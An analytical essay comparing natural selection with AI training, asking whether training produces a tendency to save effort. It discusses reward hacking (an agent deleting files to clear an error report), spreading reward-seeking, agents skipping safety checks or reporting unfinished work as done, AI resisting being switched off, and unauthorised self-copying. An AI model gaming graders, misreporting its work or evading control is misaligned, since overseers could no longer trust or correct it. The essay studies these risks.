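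### When effort is part of the reward

People also seek out effort, for example by climbing mountains or doing puzzles. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, argue that models which treat effort only as a cost miss half of the story. They describe the value of making a given effort as

Σ *p* × *V* + reward of effort − cost of effort,

where *V* is the value of each possible outcome, *p* is its probability given that much effort, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. If the reward of effort is greater than its cost, a person has a reason to choose the harder of two tasks even when the outcomes are the same. In the earlier rule for choosing between careful and quick work, the price *c* on each hour of work would then be negative.

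Animals can learn to find effort rewarding, or at least less unpleasant, if hard work regularly leads to food or praise. Psychologists call this learned industriousness. Rats that had to press a lever hard for their food later persisted longer on an unrelated runway task than rats that had only needed to press it lightly. College students and children who earned rewards for demanding tasks also tried harder at unrelated ones afterwards.

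Most of the evidence in the review shows that people and animals value things more if they have worked for them, not that they value the work itself. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves. Rats, pigeons, starlings and locusts value food more if they had to work harder for it. One explanation for the animals is that exertion leaves them tired and hungry, so the food is a bigger improvement. If so, an animal could enjoy its meal more and still dislike the work. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that there is less evidence that people and animals value effort for itself.

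### Fatigue, boredom and the first step

Selection has given animals states such as hunger and fatigue, which push them towards behaviour that usually helped their ancestors to reproduce. A starling responds to these states without calculating how many descendants a flight will bring. The states can influence behaviour even when saving effort has no further use, which may be why people prefer an easy deck of cards even when the session has a fixed length.

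Researchers don't agree on why mental effort feels costly. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) compares three theories. The cost may be an opportunity cost, or it may come from how much information a person has to process, or from the energy needed to put the brain into hard-to-reach states. The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Around four-fifths of that maintains the brain's baseline state, so the part that varies with mental work is only about 4% of the body's energy use. Even so, energy can affect how a brain works. Starving fruit flies stop forming long-term memories, which take a lot of energy to form, while their brains represent food cues more precisely.

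Boredom often has the opposite effect from fatigue. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people take on harder tasks to escape ones that are too easy, and that boredom may signal that the current activity offers little reward or information. Otto and colleagues cite studies in which opportunity costs partly explain how tired and how bored people say they are. Both feelings may therefore help people move to a better use of their time, whether that is rest or harder work.

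The argument's first step is therefore correct in saying that evolution made animals sensitive to effort, but evolution didn't give them a general wish for ease. They weigh effort against its likely benefit, and the result depends on how hungry they are, what they have learned and what else they could be doing. If AI systems had a similar tendency, they would sometimes work very hard. Every movement also uses some of an animal's energy reserves, whereas effort is a disadvantage to an AI system in training only if it lowers the system's score, as when engineers deduct points for the energy a robot uses.

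## How far does gradient training work like natural selection?

The equations for natural selection are nearly the same as those for gradient descent. This similarity is the best support for step 3 of the argument, that training gives AI systems something like the tendency to save effort that evolution gave animals. But the equations describe how traits spread without determining which traits will spread.

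### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *z̄* is the population's average and Δ means a change. An individual's relative fitness, *w*, is its number of offspring divided by the population's average number. The covariance of fitness and the trait, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and negative if they leave fewer. The other term, E(*w* Δ*z*), is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's fitness. It covers anything that changes the trait as it is passed on, such as mutation.

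Suppose that half the starlings in a flock waste 2 units of energy a day and raise 3 young each, while the other half waste 4 units and raise 1. (For simplicity, each young bird has one parent.) Relative fitness is 1.5 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, and its covariance with waste is −0.5. If the young waste exactly as much as their parents, the average falls from 3 units to 2.5. If every young bird wastes 0.2 more than its parent, the average falls only to 2.7.

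The Price equation is true of every population because it follows from the definition of an average. It would still hold if the wasteful birds raised more young, perhaps because they flew farther and found more food, and the average waste would then rise. Biologists have to study the birds to find the sign of the covariance.

### From selection to a slope

Russell Lande's equation, from the 1970s, describes selection in terms of a slope:

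Δ*z̄* = *G* × ∇ln *W̄*.

*G* is the variance of the trait in the population, and ∇ln *W̄* is how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises as the average trait increases. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives this equation from the Price equation. He assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the transmission term, and that fitness changes linearly with the trait near the population's average, so the covariance becomes the variance multiplied by a slope. In the flock of starlings, the variance is 1 and relative fitness falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of waste, so average waste changes by −0.5, as before.

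Gradient descent changes a weight by a learning rate times a slope. If training raises a score instead of lowering an error, this rule has the same form as Lande's equation, with the learning rate in place of the variance. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) compares the variance to fuel. If the starlings wasted 2.5 and 3.5 units instead of 2 and 4, the variance would be a quarter as large, and the same slope would lower the average by only 0.125 units a generation.

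With several traits, *G* becomes a table of variances and covariances, and a trait can spread without affecting fitness. If wasteful birds also tend to be bold, selection against waste will make the flock more timid. Similarly, a habit may become common in training because it tends to occur alongside something that scores well.

### One form for selection and learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the likeness to most of the methods that engineers use. He writes them all as

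Δ*θ* = *M f* + *b* + *ξ*,

where *θ* stands for the traits of a population or the weights of a network. The force *f* is usually the slope of performance. The metric *M* rescales the step, and can make it longer in some directions than in others. The bias *b* is change from other sources, such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps. The noise *ξ* averages zero. The methods differ mainly in *M* and *b*:

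| Process | Metric *M* | Bias *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of traits | Changes between parent and offspring |
| Plain gradient descent | A fixed learning rate | None |
| Newton's method | The inverse of the landscape's curvature | None |
| Natural gradient | The inverse of how strongly behaviour responds to the weights | None |
| Adam, a widely used training method | A separate scale for each weight, based on past gradients | Momentum |

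Selection needs a population, while a developer usually trains a single network. Frank argues that the comparison still holds, because only the slope, metric, bias and noise affect the size of the step. The metric can come from a population's variance or from a number chosen by an engineer. Also, as the members of a population become more alike, the slope a biologist would estimate by comparing them approaches the gradient at a single point.

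The mathematics even includes a kind of least effort. Frank describes each step as the one that gives the largest improvement after subtracting a penalty for the distance moved. For a single weight, if a step of length *d* improves performance by *f* × *d* and the penalty is *d*²/(2*M*), the best step is *d* = *M* × *f*, which is the first term of his equation. But the penalty is for changing the weights, not for how much work the trained model does, so a small change to the weights could make a coding agent write twice as many tokens.

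Frank says that his law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. Grimmer objects that it can classify the parts of any training method but cannot show whether real evolution could work that way. He instead starts from a model of evolution and asks which training methods simulate it faithfully. In the model, organisms reproduce asexually, mutations are random and have the same typical size in every direction, and an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is. Grimmer proves that if a lineage has little variation, its average climbs the slope of log fitness, with the lineage's variance as the learning rate.

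He also works out how much randomness such a simulation needs. Following only part of a population introduces chance, which biologists call genetic drift, and to a close approximation the variance of that drift must equal

*μ*² − (*V*ₙₑₓₜ − *V*),

where *μ*² is the variance that mutation adds in a generation and *V* is the variance of the group being followed. If mutation adds 0.04 and the group's variance grows from 1.00 to 1.01, for example, drift must account for the remaining 0.03. With noise of this kind, stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the slope from a random batch of examples) becomes a faithful simulation of the model. So do many versions of Newton's method and the natural gradient. Adam does not, unless someone alters its momentum.

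This result is stronger than a shared notation. Whitelam and colleagues had proved in 2021 that randomly mutating a network's weights can approximate gradient descent with noise, but Grimmer objects that their proof took its rule for accepting mutations from physics. His own result is also limited because it requires noise that developers don't normally add. Random batches make ordinary training noisy, but nothing ensures that this noise has the right size or direction.

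It is also unclear which training method evolution most resembles. Vanchurin classifies methods by the relation between their metric and their noise. In his simplest family of relations, plain gradient descent is at one end, the natural gradient is further along, and Adam is about halfway between them. Biologists have measured variation in populations extensively, but according to Vanchurin nobody has directly measured the noise covariance that would show where evolution belongs. The difference between these methods matters a great deal for a trait that starts out rare.

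### How fast does a rare shortcut spread?

Suppose that in 1% of its attempts, a coding agent clears an error report by deleting files. The grader checks only the report, so these attempts score 1.0, while all others average 0.5. In reinforcement learning, the attempts correspond to the population in natural selection, and deleting files is a trait with a frequency of 1%.

If the attempts reproduced in proportion to their scores, the average score would be 0.505 and the shortcut's new share would be

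0.01 × 1.0 / 0.505 ≈ 0.0198.

Its share would thus nearly double in one generation, from 1% to about 2%.

Now suppose a single weight controls the agent's choice. Let this weight be the logit *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of taking the shortcut. A small increase in *x* raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. At *p* = 0.01 that factor is 0.0099, so changing the weight has very little effect on behaviour. Since the scores differ by 0.5, the average score rises at a rate of 0.0099 × 0.5 = 0.00495 per unit of *x*.

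With a learning rate of 1, plain gradient ascent raises *x* by 0.00495. To find the change in the shortcut's share, we have to multiply by 0.0099 again:

*p*²(1 − *p*)² × 0.5 ≈ 0.00005.

The natural gradient first divides the slope by *p*(1 − *p*), to allow for the weight's weak effect on behaviour. It therefore raises *x* by 0.5, and the share grows, to a first approximation, by

*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 0.00495.

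This growth is about a hundred times the growth under the plain gradient. It equals the growth under selection multiplied by the average score, so a learning rate of about 2 would make the two growths equal on this first step.

The gap narrows as the shortcut becomes more common, and at a share of one half it is only fourfold. A better comparison is therefore how long the shortcut takes to pass 50%:

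| Starting share | Selection by score | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 generations | 10 steps | about 220 steps |
| 0.1% | 10 generations | 14 steps | about 2,000 steps |

If the shortcut starts out ten times rarer, selection needs only three more generations, because the shortcut's odds double each generation. Under the plain gradient, the process takes about nine times as long as it would have otherwise. So even when the same traits have an advantage in both processes, the results may differ if training stops early or another solution improves in the meantime. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, and one of its main ideas is a "rich-get-richer" effect. The habits a model brings from pretraining may therefore matter a lot.

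Adam would probably fall between the plain gradient and the natural gradient. Under Vanchurin's description of Adam, if most of the noise comes from which attempts the model happens to make, making the shortcut 100 times rarer cuts its percentage growth per step to about a tenth. The plain gradient would cut it to a hundredth, and the natural gradient would leave it almost unchanged.

Chance matters as well. In a batch of 64 attempts, a shortcut with a 1% probability per attempt has about a 53% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, an update based on that batch can't reward it directly.

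It could still reward it indirectly, since a real network has billions of weights and almost all of them affect many kinds of behaviour. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for language models in reinforcement learning that includes such effects. Without its noise terms, the change in the probability *π* of an attempt is

Δ*π* = *η* × *π* × *f*,

where *η* is the learning rate. This has the form of replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which types that do better than average become more common. But here *f* is more than the attempt's own advantage. It adds up the results of all attempts, weighted by how likely each one is and by how training on it affects the attempt in question. If the agent often earns a high score by telling the checker to ignore files, those updates might also make it more likely to delete them.

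The same equation also describes the slow spread of the isolated shortcut. Under the natural gradient, *f* would be the shortcut's advantage over the average, 1.0 − 0.505 = 0.495. Under the plain gradient with one weight, *f* is only about 0.005, because the shortcut rarely occurs and so training rarely reinforces it. "Replicator-like" accurately describes the equation's form, but two processes that fit the equation can differ a hundredfold in speed.

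### Why varied training may favour general strategies

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research presented a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls the framework Trait Selection Decomposition. Most discussion of why models acquire bad traits has relied on qualitative arguments, and van der Weij and colleagues want to test those arguments with measurements. They checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

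One of its predictions is that, with total computation fixed, training on more varied environments (tasks with their own graders) should favour strategies that work in many of them, such as reward-seeking. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 1,000 updates. Each update strengthens a local trick by 1 unit, but only in the environment where the update happens. It strengthens a general strategy by only 0.1 units in that environment, but also by 0.02 units in every other environment.

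With a single environment, the local trick gains 1,000 units and the general strategy gains 100. With 100 environments and 10 updates in each, every local trick gains 10 units. In each environment, the general strategy gains 1 unit from the updates there and 19.8 from updates in the other 99. Its total of 20.8 is about twice the local trick's gain, although neither strategy has changed.

Strategies other than reward-seeking can also be general. A coding agent that always runs the tests before it finishes will do better in many environments, though it will use more tokens in all of them. Varied training could spread that habit more easily than an effort-saving method that works on only one kind of task.

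*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, had already made a similar prediction with a more detailed toy model. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. Three quantities then decide which kind spreads:

- Skill gap: how much better the model scores when it reasons about the reward.
- Learnability: how quickly the model's skill at each kind of attempt improves with practice.
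- Transfer: how much training in one environment changes skills and habits in another.

Attempts with and without reward-seeking compete for practice. Reward-seeking spreads while it scores better, but the attempts without it are also improving and may be far more numerous. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, after which neither has an advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with higher scores and the other attempts don't improve too fast. It can also win from an equal start if it improves fast enough.

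In the model, variety matters because practice can transfer between environments. If learning to reason about one grader helps with others, each new environment adds to that practice, and reward-seeking can overcome a very low starting probability. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed is roughly a straight line, so multiplying the number of environments by some factor can make up for dividing the starting probability by another. Simulations with unequal environments gave the same general result, provided that reward-seeking improved scores on average and transferred at least as well as the ordinary skills.

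The post warns readers not to take its details too seriously. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is also thinking about the reward, which is probably unrealistic. It proposes experiments that would give language models a known skill gap and a greater tendency to think about reward, train them on one or several environments, and compare the results with the post's model. One commenter doubted that reward-seeking would be easier to learn, since task-specific motives might make the best strategies for the task more obvious. Results from real models are mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of growing reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

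For the question of effort, the most important thing *Physics of RL* omits is the resources a behavior uses. A footnote sets aside length penalties, and a commenter asked for resource use to be included. The commenter pointed out that it could favor or hinder reward-seeking. One general skill might use fewer resources than a separate skill for each environment, but if reward-seeking still relies on all those local skills, it uses extra resources. Suppose that reasoning about the grader raises the average score from 0.75 to 0.80 but takes 500 more tokens. A length penalty of 0.0001 per token would cancel the advantage exactly, and a larger one would make the habit rarer.

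Another commenter called reward-seeking a "path of least resistance" if transferring it works better than learning the local skills. "Resistance" here means resistance to changing the network, so the claim is about what is easy to learn.

### Effort and the score

The equations support a general prediction that in reinforcement learning, traits that correlate with reward tend to spread, although rare ones may spread slowly and chance or transfer can interfere. Applying this prediction to saving effort requires evidence that saving effort correlates with reward.

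Training sometimes makes an AI less likely to take the easiest path. Suppose half of a coding agent's attempts are thorough and produce a working program 80% of the time, while the other half are quick and succeed 60% of the time. If a working program scores 1 and a broken one 0, selection in proportion to score would cut the share of quick attempts from 50% to about 43%. If the developers also deducted 0.3 from each thorough attempt for its extra tokens, thorough attempts would average 0.5 and quick ones 0.6, and the share of quick attempts would instead rise to about 55%. With a deduction of 0.2, the shares would not change.

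Training can also make attempts shorter without penalizing length. If deleting files satisfies a careless grader and takes only a few steps, short attempts will become more common along with the deletions. That would be like the starlings becoming timid because the bolder birds were also more wasteful. A researcher who saw only the shorter attempts might conclude that training was rewarding saved effort, when it was rewarding a clean report. If the best way to fool the grader had been to write hundreds of meaningless tests, training would have made the attempts longer.

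The spread of quick work also doesn't show that the model has come to value ease. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes a model's actions from its motivations, and suggests that a well-rewarded action strengthens whichever motivation led to it, at the expense of others. If two motivations lead to the same actions throughout training, the score is no reason to expect one to spread more than the other.

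## Where does the comparison with evolution fail?

Wasted effort puts an animal at a disadvantage even if nobody measures it, but training penalizes an AI system for wasted effort only when it lowers the score. This difference between evolution and training matters most for the argument about effort. Several others also affect the argument, though people have mostly debated them as part of the question of whether AI systems will have the goals their developers intend.

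### A genome has little room

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, or 2 bits, so the genome would fit into about 0.75 gigabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares make this calculation in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page from the online supplement to their book, and add that much of the genome is repetitive. The genome describes only how to grow a brain, which then learns for years. Gradient descent, by contrast, sets the weights of the finished network directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

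Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, because genes can hold so little information. Their example is honesty. Our ancestors had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe, and a complete guide to lying would not fit into a handful of genes. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler solution. Gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, but it can store an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation, so a general trait is less necessary.

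The same reasoning applies to effort. A genome can't specify every situation in which a flight is worth the energy, but it can produce a general state such as fatigue, which also discourages kinds of exertion that no ancestor encountered. A large network has room for thousands of narrower habits, so it might cut long translations short and still test its code thoroughly. If training rewards saving effort on some tasks, the model may learn to save effort only on those. A general tendency to save effort is therefore less likely, but still possible, because varied training can favour strategies that work in many environments.

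Animals learn much of what they know about saving effort, as Hull's law of less work implies, but they inherit whatever makes laborious routes unpleasant. In reinforcement learning, the score replaces these inherited likes and dislikes, and developers decide what goes into it. In this respect, an AI system in training is more like a single animal than a species. An animal that never got tired would have no reason to learn the easy route unless it was in a hurry.

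### Credit for each weight

Selection acts on whole organisms, so a wasteful starling that is good at avoiding hawks may pass on both traits. Gradient descent gives each weight its own correction and doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection could get only a handful of bits of information from each generation of our ancestors, and that gradient descent gets much more from a thousand batches of text than selection does from a thousand generations.

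Training can remove a wasteful habit more precisely than evolution could, but only if the habit lowers the score. If the habit has no effect on the score, training has no consistent gradient to follow.

Reinforcement learning also assigns credit less precisely than pretraining does. In pretraining, every predicted token has its own error. A coding agent may write 50,000 tokens and receive a single score at the end, and in the simplest methods a good score makes every step of the attempt more likely, including the pointless ones. Suppose the agent needlessly rereads a file in 32 of 64 attempts, and every attempt has an even chance of success. By luck alone, the success rates of the two groups will typically differ by about 10 percentage points, so one batch may reinforce rereading and the next discourage it. Over many batches these effects tend to cancel out, so the habit may become more or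 less common but nothing steadily reduces it, whereas a starling loses time and energy on every needless trip.

### Developers can look and retrain

Developers can check whether a model is becoming lazy and change its training in response, which nobody did for starlings as they evolved. Developers choose the training data and the scoring, read records of what the model does, and can retrain it if they dislike the result. They can also penalize the use of tokens on easy questions but not on hard ones, or remove the penalty altogether. A tendency to save effort will therefore usually last only if developers want it, fail to notice it, or decide that it isn't worth fixing.

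Some ways of saving effort are hard to notice. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will inevitably judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. If an agent skips a safety check that matters in one task out of 1,000, a developer who examines the results of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the developer also prefers faster agents, this one may look like an improvement.

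### Nothing is saved by idling

Llama 3.1 405B does as much calculation for an easy token as for a hard one, so it can't finish an easy token early. It has 126 layers, and each performs about four operations in sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it goes through at most about 500 sequential steps for each token, although each step can include billions of calculations in parallel. If training happened to make the network's internal reasoning simpler, the computer would still carry out the same multiplications, so there would be no reduction in calculation for training to reward.

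A model writes more tokens when it needs a longer chain of reasoning, so total computation varies from one attempt to another. The extra computation costs money, but that cost affects the weights only if developers include it in the score, for example through a length penalty.

The nearest thing in training to an automatic penalty for effort is a limit on tokens or time. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, successful attempts that use 20,000 and 90,000 earn the same score, while an attempt that needs 110,000 fails. Unlike hunger, which grows as an animal uses energy, the limit affects the score only when an attempt reaches it. It therefore favours finishing in time, but doesn't directly favour economy on a task that would fit easily.

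People avoid thinking hard even though it takes little more energy than daydreaming, perhaps because their capacity for concentration is limited. A network's capacity is limited too, since whatever part of a layer it uses for one aspect of a problem is unavailable for another. So the fact that a network uses no extra energy to think hard doesn't by itself settle whether the comparison with evolution fails.

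But a person who withdraws from a demanding task usually has something else to do. A model in training typically has one task in front of it and gets a score for that task alone. It cannot save its concentration for later or use it to look for food. Without a charge for effort, a signal like fatigue would make the model worse at the task and bring it nothing in return, so training should tend to remove the signal if it ever appeared. (A model might still copy signs of tiredness from human writing, which is a different process from selection for fatigue.)

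### Selection continues, but weights are usually frozen

Selection continues for as long as birds breed, so a population may lose some of its thrift if food is plentiful for many generations. A model's weights usually stay fixed after its release, so its behavior fits the constraints that applied during training. A model trained under a tight token limit may stay brief even for a customer who would pay for a more careful answer, while one trained with no limit may write at length for a customer who pays by the token. Instructions and effort settings can partly correct for this.

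The lasting agent in step 4 of the argument has frozen weights, so years of working with scarce resources would not by themselves make its underlying habits less wasteful. It could write itself notes about the resources different tasks use, and reason from them. Developers could also use records of its work to train its successor. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary notes that AI systems capable of evolving could inherit acquired traits, unlike biological organisms. A more efficient method that one agent discovered could then become a habit of the next, whereas starling chicks don't inherit their parents' knowledge of the best route to a field.

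### The dispute about goals

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue for a different claim, that training an AI towards a target does not ensure that the AI will care about that target. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it produced people who want sex, sweet food and friends, and who use contraception.

Yudkowsky and Soares list these differences to strengthen this conclusion. They say human friendship depended on the narrow genome and on the particular lives of our ancestors, so gradient descent would not produce it even in an AI raised among simulated hunter-gatherers. They doubt that evolution itself would produce it again if it started over from something like a jellyfish. They also warn against general comparisons between AI and living things, though they find some narrow ones helpful. Their reasoning counts against step 3 of the argument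 about effort. If we shouldn't expect training to reproduce friendship just because evolution produced it, we shouldn't expect it to reproduce fatigue for that reason either.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison more completely. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in AI abilities that would make methods for keeping AI safe stop working. People who expect it often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. In Pope's explanation, brains learned quickly during each life, while genomes changed slowly between generations. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Before culture, death erased nearly all of that learning. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge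 accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as it could through evolution.

Developers don't train AI systems this way. It would mean letting a system learn for a billion steps, deleting it, making one small change to the starting conditions and beginning again. Pope notes that researchers have tried milder two-level methods. One used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner level as in the outer, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level. He concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution is no evidence about AI, not even as an illustration. He thinks AI progress could still speed up suddenly for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research. He also denies that people's indifference to spreading their genes is evidence about what AI systems will value.

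Animals evolved to save effort because those that wasted it had fewer young. To apply Pope's standard to effort, we can check whether training includes a similar pressure. Ordinary training doesn't, but a length penalty is fairly close. We can predict shorter answers from that penalty alone, though, so the comparison with evolution adds nothing to the prediction.

Steven Byrnes reviews this dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He sets out the evolutionary case for the leap, then argues that human evolution isn't a great analogy for advanced AI. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his alternative comparison, in which an intelligent designer, Ev, sets up the initial conditions for humanity and then goes away for 100,000 years. The important factor in this comparison is how closely anyone supervises a system that keeps learning.

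Byrnes's review also discusses autonomous learning, in which a system keeps improving without new training data from outside. A comment under Pope's post gives the examples of AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose weights improved the longer it trained, and a group of mathematicians who would know more mathematics after a month locked in a building with pens and paper. The comment says language models basically lack this ability, since nobody knows how to keep improving their weights in the same open-ended way. Pope's objection will apply less well to systems that do learn like this for long periods, if developers build them.

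According to one reply to Byrnes's review, developers give AI models a much more detailed specification than Ev gave people. Ev supplied only crude and inconsistent desires for things like food and comfort, while developers supply huge amounts of human writing and sometimes explicit rules of behaviour. The desire for comfort matters here because a system left to learn by itself might well look for easy routes if its designers had given it something similar. But nothing in the idea of autonomous learning implies that designers would give a system such a desire.

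### Is training more like breeding?

Some people think selective breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose what to select for. *The Standard Analogy* presents the argument as a dialogue between the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia observes that people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. She thinks developers are in an even better position than breeders because they can train a model from scratch on billions of examples of the right output, whereas natural selection depended only on whether genes spread and gave no guidance on how to spread them.

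Doomimir replies with examples of breeding going wrong. When people selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay fewer. When people selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. Simplicia accepts these examples but thinks that a breeder who considers the selection pressures carefully can predict such results and avoid them. When she says that today's methods seem to work well, Doomimir answers that this is to be expected, because developers have trained the models to seem good to them.

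Bullying a neighbour may be hard work for a hen, but Simplicia suggests that it was the easiest change for selection to make, given the variation already present. Neither the chickens nor the insects were trying to save effort, so the cases are evidence about easy learning. They show how a process can find an easy solution without producing an animal that prefers to save effort.

These writers disagree about whether an AI's goals will match its training target. The argument about effort needs a narrower similarity, which is that evolution penalizes effort in animals and training penalizes it in AI systems. A model could have goals that would horrify its developers and still not try to save effort, because nothing in its training penalized effort, while a model with exactly the intended goals could use very few tokens because its training penalized each one. So even if Pope or Yudkowsky and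 Soares were completely right about goals, we would still have to find out what each training run penalizes.

### Selection among models

Selection also happens among finished models. People copy or buy access to some models, and companies retire others. Developers also distil models, which means training a new, usually smaller model to imitate the output of an existing one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that this selection will increasingly shape what AI is like.

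Hendrycks's argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI models meet all three. They needn't reproduce to meet the second, because developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse successful designs, data and training environments. Hendrycks also expects AI generations to be very short, perhaps minutes long once AI systems design their own successors.

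Hendrycks expects this pressure to favour accuracy, efficiency and simplicity, along with several less welcome traits. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. An AI that has become essential to a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one that must never break it, because it has more options, some of which will be easier paths. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help an AI's information to spread, often at the expense of others, and they don't require selfish intent.

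Efficiency includes being cheap to run, and at this level there is a cost that training lacks. Somebody has to pay for chips and electricity, so if two models do equally good work, customers have a reason to choose the cheaper one. But a model that is cheap to run need not be sparing with effort. A farmer wants a plough horse that eats little and pulls hard. A small model on efficient chips can write ten times as much as a large one and still cost less. Hendrycks himself counts it as an advantage of AI systems that they can process huge amounts of information without needing sleep or losing willpower.

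Suppose that a company is choosing between two coding models, and that each failure costs it $40 of an engineer's time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens used per task | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Running cost per task | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Tasks that fail | 10% | 20% |
| Average cost of failures per task | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Total cost per task | $4.50 | $8.40 |

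Model B is cheaper to run, although it writes four times as much. The company should still buy Model A, because failures matter far more than running costs. Model B would be the better choice only if a failure cost less than $1. Where mistakes are expensive, the market may therefore favour models that take more trouble.

The pressure also depends on how companies charge. A company that sells tokens earns more when its model writes more, at least until customers compare their bills. A company that charges a flat monthly fee saves money when its model writes less. If its customers can't easily check the work, it could profit from a model that does most of a task and reports that it has done everything. Hendrycks worries about AI that only appears useful, and this model would appear to do more work than it does. The company could select for this behaviour because it saves money, without anyone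 there intending it.

### Breeders or an ecosystem?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's three conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness. Dog breeding meets all three, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because breeders removed the aggressive animals. They regard today's AI as domesticated in the same way, since people control which systems get developed and released. AI development also differs from blind evolution in that companies borrow features from one another, and engineers make large changes with some idea of what the results will be. But domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some people have bred dogs to be vicious, and an army could select the most lethal AI.

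If Boudry and Friederich are right, a model's attitude to effort will depend on what its breeders want. Müller and colleagues think this assumes too much central control. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that when anyone can download and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, so the developer's original criteria may not last.

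Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people, whose varied preferences led to many kinds of plant and dog. This seems right about effort, because someone who wants instant replies and someone who wants a long proof would select for opposite habits. There is therefore little reason to expect all models to converge on saving effort.

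Müller and colleagues also object that breeders of AI select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is a fair point about intelligence in general, but a chess program can find far fewer unexpected routes to its goal than an agent that can write software and use the internet.

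### Systems that pay for their own computation

In some artificial worlds, programs do reproduce less if copying themselves takes more effort. Boudry describes Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Suppose two programs receive equal processing time, and one needs 400 steps to copy itself while the other needs 800. The first can make twice as many copies. Tierra has also produced parasites, which leave some of the work of reproduction to other programs.

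Müller and colleagues think some AI research is moving towards such conditions. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to create a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing bugs and solving coding problems. Success on these tests largely determines which agents are used to create new ones. An agent that saved computation would therefore have an advantage only if this helped it pass.

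Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. This scenario would come closest to the conditions in step 1 of the argument. If a system had to earn or steal its computing time, any time it wasted would leave less for copying itself. But selection might not stay blind for long, because intelligent systems could plan changes to their own successors.

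Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but believe it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest with defenders, as with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe.

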